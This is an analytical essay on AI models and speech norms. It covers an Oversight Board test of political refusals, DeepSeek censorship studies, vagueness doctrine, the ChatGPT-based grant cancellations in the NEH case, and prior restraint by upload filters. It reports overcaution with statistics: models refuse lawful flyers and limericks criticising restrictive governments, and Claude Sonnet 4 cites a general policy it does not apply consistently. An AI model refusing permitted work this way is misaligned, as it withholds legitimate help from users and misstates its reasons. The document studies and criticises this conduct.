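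Five of the ten jurisdictions actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The Board classed the other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, as permissive because they have no such laws or hardly enforce them. In each jurisdiction it chose four targets: a high office, a named person, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. It repeated every request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia.

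These prompts, and five others that asked for opinions or for content about violence, produced 13,524 responses. Automated classifiers sorted them into refusals and answers, and matched human reviewers' judgments on 97% of a test sample. A flyer or limerick without criticism counted as a refusal.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive ones. These are the rates for eight of the ten models:

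| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The models' explanations were often inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and in some refusals it cited a general policy against such flyers about any political leader. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited the country's lèse-majesté law, which makes insulting the monarchy a crime.

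The Oversight Board warns that such refusals could amount to "censorship-by-proxy". It gives the example of a group in Brisbane that wants to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. The protest is legal in Australia, but the group may get less help with its flyers than if it were protesting against the British government.

The other prompts gave more mixed results. The models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive places, and refused nearly all requests about violence. When they did give an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Risk was mentioned in 57% of the answers against protesting in restrictive places, compared with 12% in permissive places. A model can therefore discourage protest against a government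 without favouring it.

### Why did the models refuse?

The Board can't tell whether the pattern came from training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or a combination of these. Its results suggest other possibilities.

The models may have refused because the flyer could endanger the user. The flyer prompt began "There is a protest in" and then named the place, which could reasonably suggest that the user was in Riyadh or Bangkok, where handing out the flyer might lead to prison. The Board's Australian internet address wouldn't correct that impression unless the model received it. Most models also refused flyers more often than limericks, which would fit a concern about protesters' safety. A better test of the Brisbane example would place the protest in Brisbane.

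Taiwan's refusal rate is harder to explain by speech laws. The Board classed Taiwan as permissive, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan but 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. Perhaps some models treat anything related to China-Taiwan tensions as sensitive, whatever the law allows.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing, while its Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive places. If Google trained both on similar text, the text alone can't explain the refusals. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast at least show that a developer can avoid the pattern.

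The sample was also small, and the Board chose its ten places deliberately. In the Board's statistical model, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 27. An interval this wide leaves the size of the difference uncertain, though its direction is fairly certain.

Meta created the Board, funds it through a trust, and made one of the models in the test. The Board says Meta had no role in the research. The results don't appear to favour Meta either, since its Llama 4 Maverick refused no requests about permissive places but 30% of those about restrictive ones.

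### National norms in other tests

DeepSeek's refusals are easier to link to a government's rules. Dai and colleagues note that Chinese law requires AI companies to ensure that generated content reflects "core socialist values". In their tests, DeepSeek refused to repeat 30.9% of articles on topics sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for subtler suppression by asking DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored. The model returned an error or a blank for 12 topics. For another 72, or about 11%, its written reasoning dealt with the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's key words. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage. The researchers warn that other companies may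 unknowingly build DeepSeek's restrictions into their own products, because anyone can download its model.

That would happen only if the restrictions were in the model itself rather than in a filter on DeepSeek's servers. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues found in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* that a copy of another DeepSeek model running on their own machines gave evasive or heavily qualified answers about 15% more often than the online version. At least some of the caution is therefore in the downloaded model, though this figure covers hate speech and sexual content as well as politics.

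American norms can also show up in models built in other countries. In the study of challenged books, the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen gave warnings more often about books that people had challenged in US schools and libraries than about other books, with gaps of 11.4 and 9.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap was 10.0. All three models may have learned from the same English-language coverage of American disputes. That is a simpler explanation than Chinese regulation, which is an unlikely reason for the gaps.

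A single model may also treat users differently by place and language, which counts against one uniform global norm. Lipphardt and colleagues sent sensitive statements in 13 languages to 15 models, reaching the online models through connections in 12 countries. They classed 14.3% of responses in German and 24.9% in Zulu as evasive or qualified. When they sent political statements about Germany to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate of such responses was about 74% higher from India than from Brazil. But their definition was so broad that it included a response that simply disagreed with the claim that gay people are a burden on society, which many readers would consider a direct answer.

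### Do people and models reinforce each other?

Norms could also become fixed through feedback. If a filter rejects a word, people may stop using it in public. Developers then collect text in which the word is rare, or appears mainly in abuse by people who ignore the filter, and the next model is even more likely to reject it.

Commenters have already reworded their comments after seeing Perspective's likely verdict, and researchers have used its scores to filter training data for later models. But the claim that these steps together change what a community considers acceptable is still mostly conjecture. Feedback could also have the opposite effect, because people invent new spellings and code words that make the filter obsolete.

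*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of such feedback, though it concerns beliefs in general rather than speech norms. In its mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes private observations, and the AI combines everyone's opinions and reports the result. People treat this report as independent evidence although it already contains their own opinions, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence in the next round.

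The outcome depends on the number of people, $N - 1$, on how much the AI trusts each person, $\lambda_1$, and on how much each person trusts the AI, $\lambda_2$. The group settles on a false answer if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Here a trust of 1 means treating the other's opinion as equal to one's own, and 0.1 means discounting its reliability tenfold. With 100 people, any trust above 0.1 on both sides is enough, since $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$. Below the threshold, the group eventually finds the truth. The threshold would be much lower for a service with millions of users, though the researchers note that people may trust a summary less when it represents a larger crowd. Unlike a measurement, whether a word is insulting depends partly on what people think of it, so a community that converges on one view hasn't necessarily made an error.

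Qiu, He and colleagues then looked for signs of feedback in WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations, by measuring the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. In their main analysis, the trend in variety turned downward at each of three dates when a new version of GPT replaced an old one. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant.

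They call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Even if confirmed, the drops would concern the ideas people discuss with a chatbot, not the speech they tolerate from each other. To study speech norms, researchers could use different models to moderate similar communities and later ask members which comments they find acceptable.

### Do human institutions change faster?

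Human institutions also preserve old norms, sometimes for generations. According to UNESCO figures cited by the Oversight Board, 160 countries still treat defamation as a crime. Thailand would punish insults to its king even if chatbots didn't exist, and a model that refuses to write them only extends a restriction that people made. Human reviewers also bring habits from their upbringing and earlier training, and a platform with thousands of reviewers can't change those habits quickly.

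A company can probably correct an outdated standard faster with a model than with a workforce, because a prompt is much quicker to change and a developer can loosen a norm for everyone at once. GPT-5, for example, refused less than a third as many of the Wikipedia articles as GPT-4.1 did.

Someone still has to notice that the standard is outdated. A moderator who belongs to a community may notice when a word's meaning changes, but a model keeps applying the old meaning until a user complains or an engineer tests for it. If the model's instructions don't define the terms they use, there is no definition to update, and even correcting a written rule may not change the model's verdicts.

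Human institutions also rarely change all at once. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on US employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly had a reasonable chance of fairer treatment at another. Editors and moderators probably differ similarly. When some of them abandon an old norm early, speakers can turn to their venues, and other editors and moderators can see how the change works out. Venues that share one model lose this variety unless they give it different rules and check that it follows them.

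## When is an instruction to a model too vague to enforce fairly?

A venue that doesn't want to use a shared model's standard has to write its own rules, and it may write them badly. A user who reads the rule "Remove anything inappropriate" learns almost nothing about which posts will stay up. American courts have dealt with the same problem for a century, in laws that police officers and juries enforce. Under the vagueness doctrine, a law is void if people must guess at its meaning or officials can enforce it as they please. In Connally v. General Construction Co. (1926), the Supreme Court said that a law fails if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess what it means and "differ as to its application".

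### Annoying, disruptive, indecent

Cincinnati once made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and annoy passers-by. The city used the ordinance against a student demonstrator and against pickets in a labour dispute. The Supreme Court struck it down in Coates v. Cincinnati (1971). Different people find different things annoying, and the ordinance didn't specify whose reaction counted. The Court distinguished this from an imprecise but comprehensible standard, writing that "no standard of conduct is specified at all". The city could still punish people for blocking sidewalks, littering or assault through ordinances aimed at those things.

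A year later the Court upheld a law that also used loose words. Richard Grayned had joined about 200 people in a protest outside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, over Black students' complaints. The city convicted him under an ordinance against noise or diversions that disturb, or tend to disturb, the peace or good order of a school session. Grayned v. Rockford (1972) is the case that lawyers usually cite for the reasons behind the doctrine:

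- **Fair warning.** People should be able to find out what a law forbids before they act, or it will trap the innocent.
- **Arbitrary enforcement.** A vague law hands basic policy decisions to police officers, judges and juries, who then make them case by case and by their own lights.
- **Chilled speech.** People who can't tell where the line is will stay well away from it, and so give up things they had every right to say.

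Rockford's ordinance survived because of its school setting. Schools have a normal routine, so a court can ask whether noise interrupted lessons. The Court expected Illinois judges to punish only actual or imminent disruption, and added that nobody can expect "mathematical certainty from our language". The dictionary definition of "disturb" is hardly more precise than that of "annoy", but the ordinance tied the word to an effect that people could check.

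In Reno v. ACLU (1997), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that made it a crime to send "indecent" messages to minors online, or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. The law didn't define "indecent" and used different language for the second offense. The Court doubted that a speaker could be confident that a serious discussion of birth control, homosexuality or prison rape was legal. It held that the law suppressed too much speech among adults. It didn't formally hold the law void for vagueness, but it counted the ambiguities as part of the First Amendment problem because the law regulated speech by its content and threatened prison. Courts generally demand more precision from such laws than from, say, a licensing rule for shops.

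### How a bare instruction fares

The vagueness doctrine governs laws, and whether it applies to companies is a separate question. But Grayned's three concerns are a useful test of any rule that one person enforces against another, including a bare instruction such as "Is this comment hateful?"

Whether an instruction gives fair warning depends heavily on the word it uses. "Hateful" has a core that nearly everyone recognises, such as a call to drive an ethnic group out of town, so, like "indecent" in Reno, it is unclear mostly at the edges. "Inappropriate" is closer to "annoying", because its meaning depends on whose sensibilities count. A human official would have to supply some sensibility to apply it, and a model supplies one it acquired in training, which neither the user nor the operator can read anywhere.

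When a model enforces a rule, arbitrariness can come from the operator, who chooses the model, the wording, the threshold and whose speech to check. The model itself has no history with the person who wrote the post, unlike a police officer who dislikes a demonstrator and can decide that the demonstrator is annoying. In a comparison by Fasching and Lelkes, Mistral's moderation service scored attacks on "woke people" far higher than OpenAI's did. An operator who knew this could decide how to treat such posts by choosing a supplier, without ever writing down a policy on them.

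In the McClatchy study, many commenters reworded a comment after seeing a classifier's likely verdict. Many presumably removed an insult, as intended, but others may have removed something harmless, and the study's figure doesn't separate the two groups. A user who suspects that identity words get comments flagged might cut "As a Black woman" from "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment". The site would then publish the comment and record no error. False-positive rates miss this chilled speech because they cover only what people submit.

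### "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes in unusual detail how officials used a bare instruction. McMahon, a federal judge in New York, decided the case, American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities, on 7 May 2026.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and museum programmes. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end support for "diversity, equity, and inclusion", or DEI. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created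 to cut spending. Neither had any experience of government, grants or judging humanities projects.

Fox first searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then turned to grants that the staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a factual answer of less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No". He didn't define DEI, and later conceded that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

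Even with a definition, this would have been a poor way to get a careful judgement. The words "at all" set the lowest possible bar, since almost any project about people relates in some way to diversity or inclusion. The model had to give its verdict before its reason, so the reason couldn't inform the verdict. McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for termination, and obliged. That is possible, but the wording of the question is enough to explain a flood of "Yes" answers. These are some of the projects it labelled as DEI:

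| Project | ChatGPT's reason, in short |
|---|---|
| An edition of all surviving inscribed laws from classical Rome | Contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| A museum pavilion for a full-size whale skeleton | Creates an inclusive and impactful experience |
| Repairs to the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York | Celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | Shares valuable cultural heritage |
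| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced municipal officials |

Other answers followed a recognisable pattern. ChatGPT labelled the anthology In the Shadow of the Holocaust: Short Fiction by Jewish Writers from the Soviet Union as DEI because it explored Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust and themes of witnessing, memory and resilience. It also labelled a discussion series on Chinese American veterans as DEI. But it answered "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature, on the ground that it focused on veterans. The obvious difference between the two veterans' projects was ethnicity. The model seems to have applied something like a standard, but nobody had written or approved it.

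Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets he used to select grants for termination. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, didn't know that the answers came from ChatGPT. On 1 April 2025 he wrote to Fox that projects should keep their money if the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but he acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Over three days DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, and kept only about 40 of those awarded under Biden.

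The version of the letter that McMahon reproduces told recipients that their grant no longer served NEH's needs and priorities and that the agency was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. It didn't mention DEI, ChatGPT or the reason in the spreadsheet, so a scholar of Roman law would not have known to argue that the subject has nothing to do with DEI.

### The court's answer, and the question it didn't reach

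Government lawyers defended the cuts as a lawful way to carry out the president's directives and reduce spending, as Collins reported in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026). They also argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT, not the government. McMahon rejected this argument, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an intermediary step, but the government couldn't point to one case where he had disagreed with a DEI label and let the grant continue.

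The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on the case, suggests that this answer could set a precedent for other disputes over AI. A trial court's opinion doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault. If an agency weren't responsible for classifications produced by software, it could avoid constitutional limits by using software to make them.

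McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds:

1. The terminations violated the First Amendment. They were viewpoint discrimination, meaning that the government treated speech worse because of the opinion it expressed. They also penalised grants for their association with the previous administration.
2. They violated the equal protection guarantee that courts read into the Fifth Amendment, because DOGE used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as grounds for ending grants.
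3. DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants. Congress had given the power over NEH funding to the agency's chairperson, and no statute gave DOGE any part of it.

McMahon did not base her ruling on vagueness. She noted that DEI was undefined, and at one point described the test as whether a project related to DEI, "whatever that might mean to ChatGPT". But her First Amendment ruling doesn't depend on whether the label was clear or accurate. She found many of the classifications incoherent and held that this didn't matter, because DOGE had set out to eliminate ideas it disfavoured and had ended grants it believed expressed them. She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give reasoned explanations for their actions. The quality of the prompt might have mattered more to those claims.

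So the case illustrates a vague instruction but sets no precedent against vague instructions. The government would still have lost with a precise prompt. Fox testified that a film about the 1873 Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black citizens, counted as DEI because it focused on a single race. If he had put that definition in the prompt, ChatGPT might not have flagged the projects about the Roman laws and the whale. But it would have picked out projects about Black history more reliably, which would have made the discrimination even plainer.

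McMahon declared the terminations unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing them, but her order didn't require it to pay out the money immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), the first-named plaintiff. ACLS told grant holders to keep filing for reinstatement, because the government still had to comply during the appeal. According to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), the plaintiffs also appealed over the closing of NEH offices and programmes, but that appeal doesn't concern the ChatGPT classifications.

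### Why funding rules can be looser

If the plaintiffs had relied on vagueness, National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley (1998) would have counted against them. Congress had told the arts endowment, NEH's sister agency, to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs and values when it awarded grants. Four artists, including the performer Karen Finley, argued that nobody could know what this meant. The Supreme Court agreed that the words were opaque and might be too vague in a criminal law. But it held that when the government acts as a patron, "the consequences of imprecision are not constitutionally severe". An artist who misjudges the standard loses a grant rather than going to prison. The Court also pointed out that public bodies routinely award scholarships and grants for "excellence", which is no clearer than "decency".

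This makes it hard to claim that a bare instruction is too vague to use in sorting grant applications. A funder with money for 50 projects and 500 good applications has to use judgement that it can't fully write down. A government lawyer could add that Fox's prompt wasn't a law, because it forbade nothing and no scholar had to obey it.

There are still good reasons to treat the humanities grants differently. Finley concerned a factor to consider when choosing applicants, whereas DOGE took away awards that people had already won and arranged their lives around. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, had to take leave from her teaching job as a condition of her grant, and NEH cancelled the rest of it partway through the year. An imprecise standard does more harm to someone in her position than to a disappointed applicant.

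The scholars also had no chance to comply, since the test didn't exist when they applied. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2012). The broadcasting regulator had changed its policy so that a single swear word or a moment of nudity could count as indecent, then applied the new policy to programmes that had already aired. The Court set the decisions aside because the broadcasters had received no fair notice, so it didn't have to decide whether the new policy was itself too vague. Scholars whose grants were cancelled under a new test may do better with this argument than by claiming that the word "DEI" is too vague, though a court would still have to decide how far the argument extends to funding.

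McMahon stresses that Finley doesn't permit viewpoint discrimination. Officials may use loose criteria to choose among projects but not to punish opinions. But loose criteria make such punishment harder to prove. In this case the plaintiffs had Fox's spreadsheets, his prompt and his sworn testimony. The government at first produced only 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and the rest came out because the judge ordered it to produce more.

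### A definite question about unread books

A model needs the relevant facts to apply even a clear rule fairly. In 2023 Iowa passed a law that required schools to remove library books with descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act. The state's criminal code already defined "sex act", so the phrase was fairly definite, at least compared with "inappropriate". Two people who had read the same novel would usually agree on whether it contained such a scene.

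Administrators in the Mason City school district compiled a list of commonly challenged books and dropped those challenged for reasons other than sexual content. Without consulting the books themselves, they asked ChatGPT whether each remaining book in their libraries contained a description or depiction of a sex act. They removed the 19 titles for which it answered yes, including Beloved, The Handmaid's Tale and Friday Night Lights, a work of journalism about high-school football.

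ChatGPT had only the titles, so it had to rely on what its training text contained about each book, which for a much-disputed novel includes many arguments about it. This is risky because Mason City's list consisted of challenged books, and Yu and colleagues found that even leading models sometimes bring up sexual content when asked about challenged books that contain none. Such an answer would be a factual error, not a matter of interpretation.

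Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent responsible, told Popular Science that the district had more important things to do than protect children from books, but had to obey the law and wanted a process it could defend. Staff could not check every library book against the new requirements before the start of term. Her defence is reasonable, since the legislature had imposed a large task at short notice, and her method at least used the law's wording and left alone the books that nobody had challenged over sex. But the last step was weak, because staff could have looked up the relevant passages in 19 books, using the model's answers as a list of places to look.

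A dispute in Greater Manchester in 2025 and 2026 over 193 school-library books raises the different question of whether an AI system chose the books or only wrote the reasons for removing books that staff had already picked. Dated records could settle this, because people must have made any list that is older than the first prompt.

If the AI chose what to remove, a vague instruction would have left the school's policy to the model, as in the humanities case. If it only wrote the reasons, the staff set the policy, but the 193 fluent explanations could make it look as though they had applied a standard when they had none. A parent or librarian who disputed a removal would then be arguing against a text that had played no part in the decision. The American doctrine doesn't apply in England, but European human-rights law has a similar rule that restrictions on expression must be "prescribed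 by law". Since 1979, the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted this to mean that the law must be precise enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions.

### Does consistency cure vagueness?

Defenders of automated judgement can argue that the vagueness doctrine exists to control people. Officers and juries differ from each other, get tired and bear grudges, so the law has to limit their discretion with precise wording. A model that gives the same answer to the same text every time would need fewer such limits. On this view, a bare instruction is acceptable as long as the model applying it is stable.

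Suppose Cincinnati had responded to the Supreme Court by appointing a single officer to decide what was annoying, and that whistling always annoyed this officer but political leafleting never did. Two whistlers would now get equal treatment, which is an improvement. But a newcomer still couldn't learn from the ordinance that whistling was forbidden, and the city council still wouldn't have decided to forbid it. The objection in Grayned to handing over "basic policy matters" would still apply, because the council would have handed them to this officer just as completely as to a hundred inconsistent ones.

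Consistency can also make discrimination more thorough. If ChatGPT had answered "Yes" for every project about Chinese American veterans and "No" for every project about veterans in general, it would have been perfectly consistent while discriminating in the way McMahon condemned. Less consistent answers would have let a few of the projects about Chinese American veterans through.

The argument would be stronger if the operator published the prompt and let anyone run a text through the same model before posting it. Users would then have a reliable answer about their own case in advance, which Cincinnati's demonstrators never had, even if nobody could state the standard. People already live with standards of this kind. Justice Potter Stewart, who wrote the opinion in Coates, is best known for saying of hard-core pornography that he couldn't define it but knew it when he saw it. Vague legal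 words such as "reasonable" also become clearer over time as courts publish decisions about them. In Coates, Ohio's highest court had done nothing to narrow "annoying", while in Grayned the justices could draw on how Illinois courts read similar laws. A large public record of a model's verdicts might clarify a vague instruction in the same way.

This may be good enough for a low-stakes forum. One of its two main weaknesses is that it depends on the model staying the same. Commercial models can change within weeks without notice, and even new punctuation in a prompt can alter individual verdicts. A user could check a post on Monday and have it removed on Friday, even though the operator believes the policy is the same. The broadcasters in the FCC case had a similar complaint, although the FCC knew it had changed its policy.

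The other weakness is that a verdict on one text doesn't tell the user what the rule is. If the model rejects a draft, the user can change words until it passes, but won't know which change mattered or whether the original point was forbidden. People who discover a limit only by having their writing rejected tend to avoid saying anything close to it afterwards, which is the chilling effect that worried the Court in Grayned. They also can't argue that the limit is in the wrong place. A user can object that a rule against negative stereotypes would forbid satire, but if the model only answers "Yes", the user can object only to the result. Court decisions clarify a vague word because judges give reasons that bind the next judge. A model's past verdicts don't bind it, and its stated reasons may not have influenced them.

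Consistency therefore only partly addresses the second concern, that different enforcers will treat people unequally. Publicity and a frozen model would help give people fair warning, but neither supplies the policy decision that somebody with authority was supposed to make. McMahon's reply to the ChatGPT defence makes this more awkward for public bodies, because it means a government is responsible for whatever standard its model applies, even one that no official can state.

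### Measuring ambiguity by disagreement

An operator would like to know how vague an instruction is before enforcing it. A proposal from October 2026 would measure a policy's ambiguity by how much raters disagree when they apply it to cases. This tests experimentally how much people "differ as to its application," in Connally's phrase.

There are several ways to calculate disagreement. A simple one asks how often two randomly chosen raters give different verdicts. If $k$ of $r$ raters say that a case breaks the policy, the share of pairs who disagree is

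$$d = \frac{2k(r-k)}{r(r-1)}$$

and the average of $d$ over all the cases is a score for the policy. Suppose ten people judge three comments under the bare instruction "Is this hateful?" All ten say yes to a racist threat, one says yes to "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment", and five say yes to a joke about a nationality. The values of $d$ are 0, 0.20 and 0.56, and the average is 0.25. The operator then adds a definition that covers attacks on people for their race or nationality and excludes mild teasing. Now nobody flags the second comment and only two people flag the joke, so the average falls to 0.12. These numbers are invented, but an operator could run the exercise in an afternoon, and the joke would show which sentence of the policy still needs work.

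People can apply even carefully written rules inconsistently. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, annotators with detailed guidelines still disagreed often, though less often under the rule against usable instructions than under the other two rules. It is easier to judge whether a text contains practical guidance than what its author meant, just as it is easier to judge whether someone disrupted a lesson than whether they were annoying.

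The humanities case is a cruder example. Shown examples from the spreadsheet, McDonald said that projects on the Colfax Massacre, African American newspapers and the digitising of old flap books were not DEI. Two officials of the same administration, working from the same executive orders, disagreed about what DEI covered. Lawyers picked those examples to make a point, so we can't use them to estimate how often officials would disagree. A test on 50 randomly chosen grants would have taken a few people a day or two, and could have shown DOGE that its question had no settled meaning.

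Raters may disagree for reasons other than a vague policy. They may be careless, understand a rule but dislike it, or lack facts that the policy requires, as anyone would who had to judge Mason City's books by their titles. To separate these causes, an operator would have to ask raters for their reasons and check whether they cite different readings of the same sentence. The choice of test posts also matters, because a policy will look clear if most of them are obviously acceptable. If only 5% of posts break a rule and two raters each flag 5% at random, they will still agree on about 90% of posts. An operator should therefore correct the agreement score for chance, as in the audit of reclaimed slurs.

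Low disagreement can mislead too. Raters who share a background may agree because they share a prejudice. A panel unfamiliar with African American English might unanimously find "I ain't bothering nobody" hostile, which would give the policy a high score for clarity. The raters therefore need to include people the policy will govern, since those people are owed fair warning. Using five language models instead would save money but probably overstate the policy's clarity, because models often make the same mistakes.

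## Is automated screening before publication a prior restraint?

A news site with a clear rule against hateful comments can use a language model to enforce it before or after publication. It can publish "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and remove it later if the model flags it, or it can screen every comment first and publish only those that pass. The false-positive rate could be the same either way, but American courts would judge the two methods very differently if a government used them. A prior restraint is a government measure that blocks speech before publication rather than punishing it afterwards, and courts apply a heavy presumption that it is unconstitutional.

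### Why US courts treat blocking as worse than punishment

In 1927 a Minnesota court ordered The Saturday Press to stop publishing. The newspaper had put out nine issues, which mostly covered crime and accused officials of failing to deal with it. State law let judges suppress a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance unless the publisher proved that the accusations were true and that he had good motives for printing them. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), and the majority called this arrangement "of the essence of censorship".

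The opinion quotes the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought that a free press meant freedom from "previous restraints", but that anyone who published something illegal could be punished afterward. This can seem backwards, since prison hurts a writer more than a blocked article does. The opinion also quotes a critic's reply that the right to publish would be worth little if the government could then punish harmless publications. American law therefore limits both blocking and punishment, but it is stricter about blocking.

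There are good reasons to be more wary of censorship before publication than of punishment afterwards. When the government prosecutes an author, readers have usually seen the text and can judge whether the government is overreacting. A prosecutor needs evidence and a trial for each case and so has to choose which cases to bring, while a censor routinely reviews everything. A censor also has to guess what harm a text would do. Legal scholars call this "adjudication in the abstract", as Vargas Penagos (2025) explains in *The digital prior restraint*, a study of upload filters in European law.

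A government can restrain speech without formal power to ban it. In the 1950s and 1960s, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. It could only recommend prosecution, but police followed up its notices, and one distributor stopped circulating the listed books. In an opinion reprinted in Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism*, the Supreme Court called it naive to accept the state's claim that the lists were just legal advice, and said that people don't lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats". The justices ruled against the commission by 8 votes to 1, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan*. By the same reasoning, an official who threatens a platform until it tightens its filter may be imposing a prior restraint, even if no law mentions filters.

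In City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co. (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge a permit ordinance without first applying for a permit. Lakewood, Ohio, required newspapers to get the mayor's permission before putting newsracks on public property, and the ordinance set no real limits on the mayor's reasons for refusing. A newspaper that needs the mayor's approval every year may go easy on the mayor, and without standards a court can hardly tell whether a refusal punished critical coverage. A government filter that ran on a bare instruction would have the same defect, because speakers would need advance approval from a system with no stated grounds for refusal.

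### What the Supreme Court required of film censors

A Baltimore theatre owner named Freedman showed the film Revenge at Daybreak without first submitting it to Maryland's Board of Censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) overturned the conviction. The Court accepted that a state could require advance submission of films, but only with three safeguards. Neither Maryland's board nor a typical upload filter provides them:

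| Safeguard | Maryland's board | Typical upload filter |
|---|---|---|
| The censor has to prove that the speech is unprotected | The exhibitor had to go to court and prove that the film was protected | A score above the threshold is enough, and the user has to argue against it |
| The censor must promptly approve the work or go to court, and any block in the meantime must be brief | The board had no deadline, and its ban lasted until a court reversed it | The verdict takes seconds, but the block has no end date |
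| A court must reach a final decision promptly | One film's appeals took six months | The company decides, and a court does so only if the user sues |

The filter's one clear advantage is its speed. In a later case about film censorship in Chicago, the U.S. Supreme Court found that 50 to 57 days was too long a wait before court proceedings began. A model takes seconds, so people whose posts are accepted won't notice the wait. As Vargas Penagos points out, the serious delay comes when a filter wrongly blocks a post and the user has to appeal. Winning that appeal a week later does little for a comment on that morning's news.

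A quick decision can be careless. In 1971, when the US government tried to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, three Supreme Court justices complained that they had less than a week to decide.

The burden of proof matters because many people never appeal. In the last quarter of 2024, Facebook restored 1.39 million pieces of content that it had acted against under its policy on nudity and sexual activity. It restored only 92,700 of them without an appeal, according to figures Vargas Penagos cites. These figures include content that Facebook removed after publication, but a user whose upload never appears has to do at least as much to get it published.

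A large platform could not literally meet Freedman's requirement of a court decision. If it blocked 100,000 posts a day, it would have to start 100,000 lawsuits a day. Freedman left states some room to design their own procedures, and the Court pointed to a New York law on obscene books as a model. That law guaranteed a hearing one day after the two sides had set out their dispute, and a decision within two days of the hearing. Maryland later amended its statute to put the burden on the board and provide for prompt review. Justice William Douglas would have banned film censorship altogether, however fast the censors worked.

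### Would a more accurate filter solve the problem?

Policymakers and technology companies often present AI as the answer to filtering's mistakes. Llansó (2020), in *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, rejects that answer. Freedman suggests how to reconstruct the argument:

1. An upload filter, like a licensing board, decides whether a text may appear before any reader has seen it.
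2. Courts object to licensing largely because of its procedure. The censor decides alone, the speaker has to get the decision undone, and the public doesn't find out what it missed.
3. A more accurate model blocks fewer acceptable texts but leaves this procedure unchanged.
4. Better accuracy therefore doesn't remove the objection.

Freedman's film is good evidence for this view. The board would have judged it correctly, but the Court reversed his conviction because the system lacked safeguards.

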